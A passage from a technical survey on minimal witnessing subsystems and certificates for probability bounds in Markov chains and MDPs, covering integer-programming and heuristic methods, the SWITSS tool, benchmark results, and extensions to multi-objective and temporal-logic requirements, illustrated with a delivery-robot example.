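which is true whatever p(s0) is. The solver could pick "wait", set p(s0) to 1 and return {s0} as a witness, although a robot that waits forever delivers nothing. In 2014, Wimmer and colleagues added conditions that rule this out. They give a number r(s) to each state from which some scheduler can avoid goal altogether. If the scheduler picks an action that leads only to such states, at least one of the next states must be in the subsystem and have a larger number. "Wait" fails this test because it leads only back to s0. Under the assumption that every run ends in goal or fail, the extra conditions are unnecessary, as Funke and colleagues point out.

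Wimmer and colleagues also tried SMT solvers, which handle logical formulas with arithmetic. Most of these solvers could not minimise, so the program ran them repeatedly to find a subsystem within a size limit, adjusting the limit by binary search. This was much slower than solving the MILP, probably because the formula contains many either-or conditions and the solver has to try the cases separately.

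Adding redundant conditions can make the MILP faster to solve, for example that every kept state other than s0 has another kept state as a predecessor. Every smallest subsystem satisfies them, but they can help the solver rule out cases earlier when those cases cannot lead to a smallest subsystem. The program LTLSubsys implements the 2014 version.

### The quotient-sum heuristic

Funke and colleagues also propose a heuristic that needs only ordinary linear programs, which computers can solve in polynomial time. For a universal bound, it works as follows:

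1. Give every state the weight 1.
2. Find a certificate **z** ≥ 0 with the smallest weighted sum of entries.
3. Change the weight of each state s to 1/z(s), or to a very large number C if z(s) = 0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, and return the support of the last certificate.

The first round makes the sum of the entries small, but a certificate with a small sum can still have many small positive entries. The new weights penalize such entries heavily. They also make the weighted sum resemble a count of states, since each positive entry z(s) of the old certificate now contributes z(s) · 1/z(s) = 1.

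For the robot at λ = 0.85, the first linear program is to minimise z(s0) + z(a) + z(b) + z(c) subject to

0.85 ≤ z(s0) ≤ 0.8 · z(a) + 0.2 · z(b),

z(s0) ≤ 0.9 · z(a) + 0.1 · z(c),

z(a) ≤ 0.95, z(b) ≤ 0.8, z(c) ≤ 0.5.

We can set z(s0) to its lowest permitted value, 0.85. Under the condition for route α, lowering z(a) by 0.01 would require raising z(b) by 0.04, so it is best to keep z(a) at its maximum of 0.95. Then z(b) must be (0.85 − 0.76)/0.2 = 0.45. The condition for route β holds with z(c) = 0, because 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855. The solution is (0.85, 0.95, 0.45, 0), with sum 2.25 and support {s0, a, b}.

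The sum also proves that this witness is the smallest. No entry of a certificate exceeds 1, so the number of states in its support is at least the sum of its entries. This sum is at least 2.25 for every certificate, so every witness has at least three states. The second round uses the weights 1.18, 1.05, 2.22 and C and returns the same certificate.

The heuristic does worse on the robot's existential bound. The first round now finds the smallest total flow that delivers 0.85 to goal. Route α delivers 0.92 with a total flow of 2, one unit through s0 and one through a and b together. Route β, if it uses only a, delivers 0.855 with a total flow of 1.9. Per unit delivered, α needs a total flow of 2.17 and β needs 2.22, so the linear program selects α, which requires both a and b. The second round gives β the weight C because its flow was 0, and the heuristic never switches from α. It returns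 {s0, a, b}, although {s0, a} is enough.

A universal search can also get stuck on a witness that is not the smallest. In the chain with one branch through u and w and another through v1, v2 and v3, the smallest sum for Pr(reach goal) ≥ 1/2 is 2.5. One vertex with this sum gives the smallest witness, {s0, u, w}. Another has value 1/2 at s0, u, v1, v2 and v3, and 0 at w. If the solver returns the second vertex, w gets weight C, and later rounds keep the same five states.

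In both examples, the result contains a superfluous state. Deleting states one by one and checking the bound each time would reduce the robot's witness to {s0, a}, since β is still available in s0. In the chain, this would give at best {s0, v1, v2, v3}. It could not give the three-state witness, which contains w, because w is already missing.

Funke and colleagues also noticed that the heuristic sometimes returns a larger subsystem for a lower threshold. A user who tries several thresholds can then use the smaller subsystem, found for the higher threshold, for both.

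Jantsch and colleagues found that the initial weights can matter a lot. For a universal bound, they propose starting with the inverse of the minimal probability of reaching goal from each state. For an existential bound on a Markov chain, they use the inverse of the expected number of visits. States that contribute little to the probability then have large weights from the first round. These initial weights would not help with the robot's existential bound, because the flow that determines them follows α, the route with the highest probability.

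### Working through a tree of blocks

*Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* extends the algorithm for tree-shaped Markov chains to MDPs whose states fall into blocks that form a tree. Each block may contain loops, but the system can only move down the tree from one block to another. The algorithm starts with the lowest blocks and treats each block in four steps:

1. Go through the possible subsets of the block's states.
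2. Combine each subset with every partial subsystem stored for the blocks below.
3. Compute the probability of reaching goal from each entry state, meaning a state that the system can enter from the block above.
4. Store the combination unless it is dominated, which means that other combinations of the same size or smaller make it unnecessary.

At the top block, the smallest combination that meets the threshold is a smallest witness. The algorithm can discard everything else about the lower blocks because they affect the blocks above only through the probabilities at the entry states.

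Without step 4, the algorithm would simply try all subsystems. Suppose a block has two entry states, x and y, and four partial subsystems of equal size:

| Partial subsystem | From x | From y |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| T2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| T3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| T4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The algorithm can discard T4 for either kind of bound, because T1 is better from both x and y. T3 is the average of T1 and T2, and whether the algorithm can discard it depends on the bound. Suppose the state above has one action that leads to x and another that leads to y. For an existential bound, the scheduler picks the better action, so T1 and T2 each give 0.6 and T3 gives only 0.4. The maximal probability for an average is never higher than the larger of the two maximal probabilities, so the algorithm can discard T3. For a universal bound, the worse action determines the probability, so T1 and T2 each give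 0.2 and T3 gives 0.4, and the algorithm must keep T3. With this kind of bound, it can discard a partial subsystem only if a single other one is at least as good from every entry state.

*Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* also describes a filter for step 1. It rejects a subset if some state in it has no predecessor in the subset and is not an entry state, or has no successor in the subset and no transition to another block. The paper's test case is a file transfer protocol with a counter that never decreases, so the states can be divided into blocks by counter value. A block has up to 37 states and so can have more than 100 billion subsets, but at most 15 subsets per block pass the filter.

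The algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case, and the user has to supply the blocks. Finding a division whose largest block is as small as possible is NP-hard. The 2021 implementation accepts only Markov chains and returns the size of a smallest witness but not the witness itself.

### SWITSS

SWITSS, a Python program published by Jantsch and colleagues in 2020, contains the exact integer programs and the quotient-sum heuristic. The tree algorithm was later added to it. SWITSS works as a library or as a standalone tool. The user supplies a Markov chain or an MDP as a list of transitions or in PRISM's modelling language. SWITSS then removes states that are unreachable or cannot reach goal, and merges all target states into one. It still requires every run to end in goal or fail.

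SWITSS users can run the optimisation with a commercial solver (Gurobi or CPLEX) or an open-source one (CBC or GLPK). The tool searches for witnesses for both universal and existential bounds, and according to Jantsch and colleagues, it was the first to cover both with exact and heuristic methods. A separate module produces and checks Farkas certificates for all four kinds of threshold claim, including upper bounds. If a claim is false, the module reports this instead of returning a certificate.

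SWITSS can minimise the number of labels in a witness instead of the number of states. The integer program then has one variable σ(l) for each label l, and the condition z(s) ≤ σ(l) for every state s with that label. In the earlier example where b and c share the label "courtyard", leaving out c does not reduce the number of labels, so the solver may return a certificate whose support is the whole model. In the quotient-sum version, the weights apply only to the label variables.

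The result can be drawn as a graph, with the states outside the witness in grey and the user's labels in other colours. If the witness comes from a certificate, Jantsch and colleagues also print the certificate's values in the graph, at the states for a universal bound and at the actions for an existential one. For the robot, the drawing would show 0.85 at s0, 0.95 at a and 0.45 at b. A reviewer could check the guarantee from the drawing if it also showed the transition probabilities, including those into c.

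## Benchmark experiments: how small witnesses are and how long they take

Researchers have measured witness sizes and running times on a handful of standard models. In the best cases, witnesses for existential bounds with low thresholds contained less than 1% of the model's states. Witnesses for universal bounds close to the true probability needed almost the whole model. Heuristics usually took seconds or minutes on models with tens of thousands of states, while exact programs often timed out, sometimes on models with only a few hundred states.

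### The benchmark models

Most of the experiments use models from PRISM's benchmark suite, and four families of models recur:

- The crowds protocol hides who sent a message on the Internet by passing it between members of a group before delivering it. Some members are corrupt, and the event of interest is that they identify the sender.
- The bounded retransmission protocol (brp) sends a file in chunks over an unreliable network and resends each lost chunk only a limited number of times. The event is that the sender cannot tell whether the file has arrived.
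- In the randomised consensus protocol, several processes reach agreement by flipping coins that move a shared counter up or down. The scheduler decides which process moves next, and the event is that all of them have decided.
- In the CSMA protocol, several stations share one data channel, and a station that finds it busy waits before trying again. The event is that every station has delivered its message.

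The first two models are Markov chains and the last two are MDPs. Numbers after a model's name set its size. For example, brp-512-2 models the sending of a file of 512 chunks with two retransmissions allowed. Researchers can increase these numbers to test a method on larger models. The event of interest is treated as the goal even if it is undesirable, in which case the witness serves as a counterexample.

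Benchmark experiments show how different methods perform on the same models. PRISM can compute the true probabilities in seconds, so researchers know how far each threshold is from the true value. But the models are a small selection of protocols, many of them highly repetitive, so witnesses for other systems, such as a robot controller, may not be as small.

### Smallest witnesses at low thresholds

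Wimmer and colleagues published a detailed table of witness sizes in 2014, extending their 2012 experiments, which had mainly covered Markov chains. Their program LTLSubsys ran the solver Gurobi in a single thread, with limits of one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory. The table below gives some of their results. All the bounds for MDPs are existential.

| Model | States | True probability | λ | Smallest witness found | Time |
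|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowds-5-4 | 3,515 | 0.235 | 0.1 | 83 | 5 s |
| crowds-5-8 | 68,740 | 0.591 | 0.1 | 83 | 3 min |
| crowds-12-6 | 829,669 | 0.332 | 0.1 | 270 (minimum at least 249) | over 1 h |
| brp-512-2 | 21,509 | 2.61 · 10^−5 | 10^−5 | 3,263 | 19 s |
| Leader election | 458,847 | 1 | 0.5 | 229,389 | 8 min |
| consensus-2-2 | 272 | 1 | 0.1 | 15 | 36 min |
| consensus-2-4 | 528 | 1 | 0.1 | 35 (minimum at least 12) | over 1 h |
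| csma-2-6 | 66,718 | 1 | 0.1 | 415 | 39 min |

The two smaller crowds models differ only in the number of rounds in which members send messages. Going from four rounds to eight makes the model about twenty times as large, but the smallest witness still has 83 states. The threshold stays at 0.1 while the true probability rises from 0.235 to 0.591, so the extra rounds add probability that isn't needed to reach the threshold. The witness for crowds-5-8 contains only 0.12% of the states, partly because the threshold is so low.

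The leader election model shows that even a moderate threshold can require a large witness. In this protocol, eight computers in a ring each draw one of four numbers, and the one with the highest unique number becomes the leader. If no number is unique, they draw again. Each combination of draws is equally likely and leads to its own branch of the model. A small group of branches therefore has little probability, so a witness for a threshold of 0.5 needs about half the states.

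For the consensus and CSMA models, the threshold is only a tenth of the true probability. Safety reviewers usually have to judge claims much closer to the true value, so these sizes are a poor guide to the size of the witnesses they would receive.

The running times are also favourable, because Wimmer and colleagues tried every combination of their optional redundant conditions and reported the best result for each model. Without these conditions, the program did not finish csma-2-2, a model with 1,038 states, within an hour. With the best combination, it took 11 minutes. But on csma-2-6, the program was fastest with none of them. A user who does not know which combination to choose may have to wait longer than the times in the table.

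On a crowds model with 396 states, an SMT solver took more than two hours to find the smallest witness, which has 39 states. Gurobi solved the corresponding integer program in 0.09 seconds.

### How much larger the path searches' witnesses are

Wimmer and colleagues compared their exact results with those of two programs that collect probable paths or states: COMICS, with its global and local searches, and DiPro, which includes a best-first search from Aljazzar and Leue's work.

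| Model | LTLSubsys | COMICS, global | COMICS, local | DiPro, best-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowds-5-8 | 83 | 143 | 89 | 117 |
| crowds-12-6 | 270 | 591 | over 1 h | 1,260 |
| brp-512-2 | 3,263 | 9,140 | 15,713 | 15,875 |

None of the three searches gave the smallest result on every model. COMICS's global search took less than a second on brp-512-2 and about four seconds on crowds-12-6, but its witness for crowds-12-6 was more than twice as large as the one the exact program had found when it reached its one-hour limit. The exact program also gives a lower bound, which a path search does not. This bound implies that the program's 270-state witness is at most 21 states larger than the minimum.

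DiPro probably did not remove any relevant states from brp-512-2. Its result has 15,875 states, exactly as many as the version of this model that Funke and colleagues later used, after merging the states from which the event can no longer occur. Similar preprocessing may explain why crowds-5-8 has 68,740 states in the 2014 experiments and 27,849 in a later study.

Neither COMICS nor DiPro's best-first search accepts MDPs. DiPro's other methods found a witness of 25 states for consensus-2-2, where 15 are enough, and one of 518 states for csma-2-6, where 415 are enough. They ran out of memory on consensus-2-4, which has only 528 states.

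Wimmer and colleagues also varied the threshold for crowds-5-6 from 0 to 0.42, just below the true probability of 0.427, and allowed five hours per run. The heuristic witnesses became larger relative to the smallest ones as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.23 and above, the exact program usually ran out of time but still returned the best witness it had found. COMICS's global search ran out of memory at thresholds of 0.33 and above, and one of DiPro's methods did so from 0.35. These searches returned no witness, because the states they collect do not form one until their probability reaches the threshold.

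### The quotient-sum heuristic at high thresholds

In 2020, Funke and colleagues tested their methods at thresholds up to the true probability. Each run had four processor cores, 30 minutes and up to 100 gigabytes of memory. They used Gurobi to solve the linear and integer programs. They then checked the resulting subsystems with PRISM, and all met their thresholds, apart from rounding differences below 10^−8 in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

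On the two main Markov chains, crowds-5-8 and brp-512-2, the exact programs timed out in almost every case. The quotient-sum heuristic took about the same time at every threshold, as expected, because the threshold is only one number in the linear programs and does not change their size. It never needed more than 200 megabytes of memory. COMICS became slower as the threshold rose because it had to add more paths. On brp-512-2, its local search stopped with an error at thresholds of 2.1 · 10^−5 and above, and its global search ran out of memory at 2.6 · 10^−5, which is almost the true probability.

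Witness sizes depended on the type of certificate the heuristic used. In a Markov chain, the two kinds of bound coincide, so a user can search for either certificate, **z** or **y**. Searching for **z** gave smaller witnesses on crowds-5-8, while searching for **y** gave smaller ones on brp-512-2. On each model, the better search gave smaller witnesses than COMICS. Funke and colleagues could not predict which search would be better, but a user can run both and keep the smaller witness.

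On crowds-2-8, the heuristic's second linear program made the witness noticeably smaller, but later rounds made no significant difference. The second round also introduced the irregularity mentioned earlier, that a higher threshold sometimes gives a smaller witness. With only one round, witness size rose steadily with the threshold.

The two MDPs were consensus-2-4, with 528 states, and CSMA-3-2, with 36,850. The heuristic took less than five minutes on each. The exact programs finished only for the universal bound on consensus-2-4. They ran out of time for its existential bound. A likely reason is that the constant K in the existential program weakens the solver's lower bounds.

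The existential bound on consensus-2-4 was also the only one of the four cases where the heuristic did not do well. In the other three, its witnesses were at least as small as the best ones the exact programs found in 30 minutes. The heuristic also missed the smallest witness for the delivery robot's existential bound.

### Why universal witnesses grow towards the whole model

The most important result for a safety review is that witness size depended on the kind of bound. Funke and colleagues found that universal witnesses on both MDPs grew towards the entire state space as the threshold approached the true minimum, which is 1 in both models. Existential witnesses could remain much smaller even at high thresholds.

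A short calculation explains this. Suppose that a model reaches goal with probability 1 under every scheduler, and let D be the set of deleted states. In the subsystem, a run fails if it enters D, and almost every other run reaches goal. Therefore, in the subsystem,

Pr^min(reach goal) = 1 − Pr^max(reach D), and

Pr^max(reach goal) = 1 − Pr^min(reach D),

where the probabilities of reaching D are those in the full model. For λ = 0.99, a universal witness can leave out D only if no scheduler enters it with probability above 0.01. For an existential witness, it is enough that one scheduler enters D with probability at most 0.01. At λ = 1, a universal witness must contain every state that any scheduler can reach, while an existential witness can leave out everything that one successful scheduler avoids.

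Even a better algorithm could therefore not have found a small universal witness at λ = 1. In the consensus protocol, schedulers can lead the system through different states by changing the order in which the processes move. A universal witness has to cover all these possibilities, while an existential witness needs to cover only one favourable scheduler.

The delivery robot shows a similar pattern, although its true minimum is 0.905. The table gives the number of states in the smallest witness, not counting the two end states.

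| Threshold λ | Universal bound | Existential bound |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 0.76 | 2 | 2 |
| Above 0.76, up to 0.855 | 3 | 2 |
| Above 0.855, up to 0.905 | 4 | 3 |
| Above 0.905, up to 0.92 | Bound is false | 3 |

When the bound equals the true minimum, the universal witness for the robot is the whole model, but other models with a minimum below 1 can have smaller witnesses. Suppose that in 1% of trips along route α, the robot went to a new place d instead of b. Even if every visit to d counted as a crash, the robot would still deliver the parcel along α with probability 0.76 + 0.19 · 0.8 = 0.912. This is above 0.905, so the witness could leave out d.

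An analyst can delete more states when the claimed bound is below the true minimum. Under every scheduler, deleting a set of states lowers the probability of reaching goal by at most the probability of entering that set. If the true minimum is 0.999 and the claim is 0.99, the analyst can therefore delete any set that no scheduler enters with probability above 0.009. If the claim is also 0.999, this argument only justifies deleting unreachable states.

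Engineers who can fix the choices in software need only an existential witness. For the robot at λ = 0.85, this witness has two states instead of three.

### Larger models and later experiments

In 2020, Jantsch and colleagues tested SWITSS on crowds-5-8 and on larger models from the other three families. Each time in the table is the longest that five rounds of the quotient-sum heuristic took across all thresholds, kinds of bound and initial weights.

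| Model | States | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| consensus-2-6 | 786 | 3.5 s |
| crowds-5-8 | 27,849 | 192 s |
| brp-1024-2 | 31,749 | 366 s |
| CSMA-2-6 | 66,720 | 513 s |

Preparing each model for the search added less than 20 seconds. The exact programs reached their 20-minute limit on all four models, so it is unknown how far the heuristic's witnesses were from the smallest. On smaller models that the exact programs could solve, the heuristic's witnesses were close to the smallest, but this is only indirect evidence about the four larger models.

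The new initial weights gave smaller witnesses on the two Markov chains and for the existential bound on CSMA-2-6. Equal initial weights worked better for the existential bound on consensus-2-6, and the initial weights made no difference for universal bounds on either MDP. CSMA-2-6 is almost a Markov chain, since it has only 70 more state-action pairs than states, so at most 70 of its 66,720 states offer a choice of action. The consensus model, with 1,170 pairs for 786 states, is a better test of how a method handles such choices. Its existential witnesses remained relatively small at every threshold tested, as in the earlier experiments on consensus-2-4.

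Exact methods can do better if they use the structure of a model. *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width* tested the algorithm for trees of blocks, with a 15-minute time limit, on versions of the retransmission protocol with 151 to 1,591 states. At the larger of the two thresholds shown, integer programming could not prove a minimum within the limit for files of 30 chunks or more. The tree algorithm took less than 100 seconds for 88 chunks. However, its running time still grew exponentially, and the protocol's chunk counter makes this model unusually well suited to the method.

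Search time depended strongly on the threshold. For a file of 20 chunks, Gurobi needed at most 2.5 seconds at each tested threshold up to 0.0005, timed out at 0.0006 and 0.0007, and took less than 25 seconds at 0.0008. For 88 chunks, the tree algorithm needed 25 seconds at 0.0008 but 14 minutes at 0.0004. A test at a single threshold can therefore misrepresent a method's speed.

In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Jantsch likewise concluded that the exact integer programs do not scale well to large models and that the quotient-sum heuristic is competitive with other methods. Jantsch published the data and code for the thesis, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on current computers.

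Users who accept larger subsystems may be able to analyze much larger models. Quatmann and colleagues used best-first search on Markov chains with 10 million states and 100 million transitions. This search returned larger subsystems than their path search did. They were looking for parts of a model that exceed a limit on expected cost, so their results do not apply directly to probability bounds.

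The timings above date from 2014 to 2021, and newer solvers and computers would probably improve on them. They would not change the minimum sizes. A witness for the leader election model will always need about half the model's states at a threshold of 0.5, and one for a universal bound of 1 will always need every reachable state. In 2025, Baier and colleagues extended certificates and witnesses to queries with several objectives, whereas the experiments here cover only single bounds.

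All these experiments measured states, time or memory, and none tested whether a witness helped readers understand a bound. The number of states is at best a rough measure of how much a witness helps. An engineer could draw the 15-state witness for consensus-2-2 on one page and follow each transition. The witness for csma-2-6 contains less than 1% of its model's states, but that is 415 states.

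## Guarantees with several objectives, unending runs or real time

A single bound on the probability of reaching the goal state is often not enough. A server, for example, should answer each request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01. It also runs until someone switches it off, so it has no final state to reach. Other systems have to meet a deadline. Researchers have extended certificates and witnesses to all these cases by translating each new guarantee into bounds on reaching end states.

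### Several bounds at once

Some combinations of bounds need no new theory. If every scheduler has to meet every bound, an engineer can certify the bounds one by one. If it is enough that some scheduler meets one of them, a single certificate will do. Two other combinations are harder:

- Some scheduler meets all the bounds.
- Every scheduler meets at least one of the bounds, but not necessarily the same one.

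Suppose the delivery robot's parcels arrive on time if it delivers them from a and late if it delivers them from b or c. The state goal then splits into two end states.

| Scheduler | Delivered | Delivered on time |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| β | 0.905 | 0.855 |
| α or β by the toss of a coin | 0.9125 | 0.8075 |

Suppose a scheduler must deliver with probability at least 0.91, and on time with probability at least 0.77. Neither route meets both bounds, but tossing a coin to choose between them does. A scheduler may therefore need to randomise to meet two bounds, although randomising never helps with a single bound.

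*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* covers both combinations. The certificate that one scheduler meets all the bounds is again a flow **y** with **yA** ≤ **δ**, where the amount arriving at each bound's end states must reach that bound's threshold. The support of **y** again gives a witness. If we delete c from the robot's model, the coin toss delivers with probability only 0.8875. But a scheduler that takes α with probability 0.87 still delivers with probability 0.912, and on time with probability 0.772, so {s0, a, b} is a witness.

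Proving the other combination, a disjunction, requires weighting the probabilities. An example is the claim that every scheduler delivers with probability at least 0.91 or delivers on time with probability at least 0.82. With weight 6 on the first probability and 1 on the second, route α gives 6 · 0.92 + 0.76 = 6.28 and route β gives 6 · 0.905 + 0.855 = 6.285, so every mixture gives at least 6.28. A scheduler that missed both thresholds would have a weighted sum below 6 · 0.91 + 0.82 = 6.28, so no such scheduler exists.

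Checking the two routes separately would not have proved this. If the second threshold were 0.85, each route would still meet one of the bounds, but a scheduler that takes α with probability 0.2 would miss both, delivering with probability 0.908 and on time with probability 0.836.

In general, the certificate consists of a vector **w** of nonnegative weights, not all zero, and a vector **z** with

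**Az** ≤ **Tw** and z(s0) ≥ **λw**.

Each column of the matrix **T** contains the probabilities of moving to one bound's end states in one step, and **λ** lists the thresholds. With a single bound and weight 1, these are the conditions for the ordinary universal certificate. As in that case, the support of a nonnegative **z** gives a witness.

As with a single bound, witnesses exist only for lower bounds, so the server's second requirement becomes "with probability above 0.99, the server never fails". For a system without a final state, this requirement concerns infinite runs.

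### Where unending runs settle

An end component is a nonempty set of states and actions in which the actions lead only to states in the set and let the system get from any of these states to any other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. By a standard result, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component with probability 1. Whether a run meets a long-term requirement therefore depends on the end component it settles in and, if the requirement also concerns the past, on how it got there.

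Now suppose that a delivery no longer ends the robot's run. After delivering, the robot patrols three rooms, d1, d2 and d3, forever. It enters at d1, where it can either wait or drive to d2. From d2 it always drives to d3, and from d3 back to d1. The three rooms and their actions form a maximal end component. A crash still leads to fail, and we require that the robot never crashes.

We turn this into a reachability problem by collapsing the three rooms into one state D. We remove the actions inside the component and give D a new action, "stay", which leads to a new end state. Reaching that end state in the collapsed model corresponds to staying in the rooms forever in the original one. The probability of never crashing is still 0.92 under α and 0.905 under β.

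If a component also has exits, D keeps the actions that leave it. A scheduler for the collapsed model may then, for example, stay with probability 1/4 and leave with probability 3/4. No memoryless scheduler can do this in the original model, because if it leaves with positive probability from a state it keeps visiting, it will eventually leave. The 2024 paper solves this by giving the scheduler one bit of memory. The scheduler randomly chooses whether to stay or leave when it enters the component, remembers the choice, and follows the corresponding rule.

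### Requirements in temporal logic

Many long-term requirements go beyond "never fail", such as "whenever a request arrives, the server eventually answers it". Engineers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "next". LTL requirements belong to the larger class of ω-regular properties, the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise.

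Baier and colleagues treat several ω-regular requirements at once. For each requirement, they use a deterministic automaton that reads the run state by state. The automaton has a list of pairs (F, E), and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits F infinitely often and from some point on stays in E. The reduction to reachability has three steps:

1. Combine the MDP with the automata, so that each state of the product also records the current state of every automaton.
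2. For each maximal end component, determine which sets of requirements a scheduler can satisfy together by staying inside it.
3. Collapse the component and add one "stay" action for each of these sets, leading to an end state for that set.

A requirement then holds with the probability of reaching an end state whose set includes it.

The second step has to consider sets of requirements because requirements can conflict within a component. In the robot's rooms, a scheduler can visit d2 infinitely often or eventually wait in d1 forever, but it cannot do both. D therefore gets two "stay" actions, one for each requirement, and none for the pair.

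Finding these sets can be hard. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether some end component satisfies every requirement in a given list is NP-complete. They translate a logical formula into an MDP with a central state and one state for each variable. Actions lead from the central state to each variable's state and back. An end component that contains the central state represents a choice of which variables are true, namely those whose states it includes. Each clause of the formula becomes a requirement with pairs such as "visit x infinitely often" or "eventually stay away from x", so an end component that satisfies every requirement gives a solution of the formula.

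### Where collapsing loses the smallest witness

A witness for the collapsed model can be turned into a witness for the original model by replacing each collapsed state with all the states it stands for. Whether a smallest witness is still smallest after this replacement depends on the kind of claim.

Suppose the robot's makers want to show that some scheduler avoids a crash forever with probability at least 0.85. In the collapsed model, a witness needs s0, a and D, which expand to the five states s0, a, d1, d2 and d3. But a scheduler that takes β and then waits in d1 never enters d2 or d3, and the subsystem {s0, a, d1} is also a witness, with probability 0.855. The collapsed model cannot produce this smaller witness, because each of its subsystems contains either all of D or none.

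For the universal claim, including only part of an end component doesn't help. If the subsystem contains d1 but not d2, an adversarial scheduler can continue from d1 and fail. The same happens in any incomplete end component, because a scheduler can reach each of the component's states from every other with probability 1, including those the subsystem omits. Deleting the rest of an incomplete component therefore never invalidates a universal witness. Baier and colleagues use this argument to prove that collapsing preserves minimality for universal claims, as long as the search counts the states or labels of the original model. For existential claims, they prove the same only if all states within a maximal end component carry the same labels.

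They also give an integer program that finds smallest existential witnesses without collapsing. To find an end component that visits each of the sets F1, …, Fk infinitely often, it uses k copies of the model. A run moves from copy i to the next when it visits Fi, and from the last copy back to the first. The program computes a circulation, which is a flow whose inflow equals its outflow at every state. A circulation that moves from one copy to the next must pass through every copy, so it visits all k sets. The 2025 software does not include this program, so the existential witnesses it produces may be larger than necessary.

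### Certifying the components

A reviewer who receives a certificate for the collapsed model also has to know that the collapse was correct. Baier and colleagues certify this with whole numbers. To show that a set of states forms an end component, they pick one state as a root and give every state two numbers, both 0 at the root:

| State | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| d1 (root) | 0 | 0 |
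| d2 | 2 | 1 |
| d3 | 1 | 2 |

Every state except the root has an action that stays inside the set and can lead to a state with a smaller first number, so every state can reach the root. Every state except the root can also be reached in one step, through such an action, from a state with a smaller second number, so the root can reach every state.

The reviewer must also check that no larger end component exists, using a rank for each component and for each state outside all components. Every action that leaves a component, or starts from a state outside all of them, must have at least one possible result with a lower rank. Each such action then has a positive chance of lowering the rank, so the system cannot move among these parts forever, whatever the scheduler does. In the robot's model, D and fail have rank 0; a, b and c have rank 1; and s0 has rank 2. An ordinary universal certificate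 needs a separate check for end components, and the same test provides it. With the extra action "wait" in s0, no ranks would pass the test, because "wait" leads only back to s0.

A breadth-first search computes all these numbers. The certificates in Jantsch's 2022 thesis used expected rewards to show that components are maximal, which required linear programming or repeated approximation.

The engineer must still certify the list of requirements that each component can satisfy. For an existential claim, the list may be incomplete, since omitting an option only makes the claim harder to prove. The engineer supplies one end component as evidence for each option used. For a universal claim, the options are the ways a hostile scheduler could violate the requirements. Omitting one could hide a violation, so the engineer must prove that every omitted option is impossible. These proofs can grow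 exponentially with the number of requirements, and the NP-completeness result implies that short ones cannot exist in general unless NP = coNP.

### Long-run averages

Some guarantees concern an average, such as the number of requests a server answers per second. In an MDP with a reward for each action, the mean payoff of a run is its long-run average reward per step. The 2024 paper adapts subsystems to this measure by replacing fail with the assumption that a run which enters the deleted part earns the smallest possible reward forever.

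For a claim that some scheduler achieves the required averages, the certificate contains one flow into the end components and another that circulates inside them. A third set of numbers records abandoned flow, which is counted at the worst reward. For a claim about every scheduler, the certificate gives each state a lower estimate of its long-run reward and a correction for short-term differences. A state can be left out if its estimate is no better than the worst case.

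### Sizes and running times

*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* reports experiments with a Python prototype, with a limit of five minutes per optimisation. The table gives the number of states in the best witnesses found for reachability and "never leave" requirements, calculated from the paper's percentages. A range shows how the number varies across thresholds. An existential claim holds if some policy meets all the bounds together, and a universal claim holds if every policy meets at least one.

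| Model | States | Existential | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-server protocol, 3 objectives | 410 | 93 | 129 |
| Client-server protocol, 4 objectives | 2,115 | 93 | 594 |
| Client-server protocol, 5 objectives | 10,610 | 93 | 2,826 |
| FireWire protocol | 14,727 | 89 to 577 | 324 to 14,727 |
| Network address assignment | 12,881 | not tested | 29 |

As the client-server model grows to 26 times its original size, the existential witness stays at 93 states, while the universal one grows with the model. The last row shows that a universal witness can also be very small. The contrast is sharper for mean payoffs, where existential witnesses for a 956-state model of dining philosophers have 9 to 21 states and universal ones have all 956.

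Some of these witnesses may not be the smallest, because the solver ran out of time on both searches in the largest client-server model and, in the FireWire model, on every existential search and two of the five universal ones. Certificates were much faster to compute. Solving the linear program for one took less than two seconds on average in every model, although preparing the model could take more than a minute.

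Baier and colleagues measured how much running time certification adds, using a faster C++ program that works with exact fractions. They first tested the division into maximal end components on 167 MDPs from a standard benchmark collection, with a time limit of ten minutes. For about 88% of the models, producing the certificate added less than 25% to the running time. In a few cases it nearly doubled the running time or reached the time limit, typically because the model had more than 15 million states or very many components.

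These figures cover only the end components. In a separate test of 165 complete queries, certification often no more than doubled the running time, but a few queries took much longer. For a single reachability bound, the fixed-point certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues were faster to compute, so the newer method is useful mainly when there are several requirements.

### Automata that may guess

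A deterministic automaton for an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For Markov chains, Baier and colleagues avoid this by using unambiguous automata, which are at most exponential in that length. An unambiguous automaton may have several possible next states, but it has at most one accepting path for each infinite run of the system, so adding up probabilities counts no run twice.

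The test case was a 128-state model of a protocol in which seven processes in a ring pass tokens around until only one token is left. The system must eventually become stable, and there must have been seven tokens exactly k steps earlier. A deterministic automaton has to remember at which of the last k steps there were seven tokens, which takes at least 2^k states. An unambiguous automaton can guess the right moment and count k steps from there. The table compares the time it takes to find a state-minimal witness.

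| k | Unambiguous: states | Time | Deterministic: states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 40 s | 18 | 311 s |
| 6 | 8 | 114 s | 66 | 485 s |
| 8 | 10 | 367 s | 258 | over 10 min |
| 9 | 11 | over 10 min | 514 | over 10 min |
| 12 | 14 | 110 s | 4,098 | over 10 min |
| 13 | 6,146 | over 10 min | 8,194 | over 10 min |

The unambiguous method was faster whenever it finished, but its times did not rise steadily with k. The automaton for k = 9 has only 11 states, so the integer program must cause most of the difficulty there. At k = 13, the translation software failed to find a small unambiguous automaton, and the advantage disappeared. The test used one protocol and a requirement that deterministic automata are known to handle badly, so the gain may be smaller for other requirements.

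### Real time

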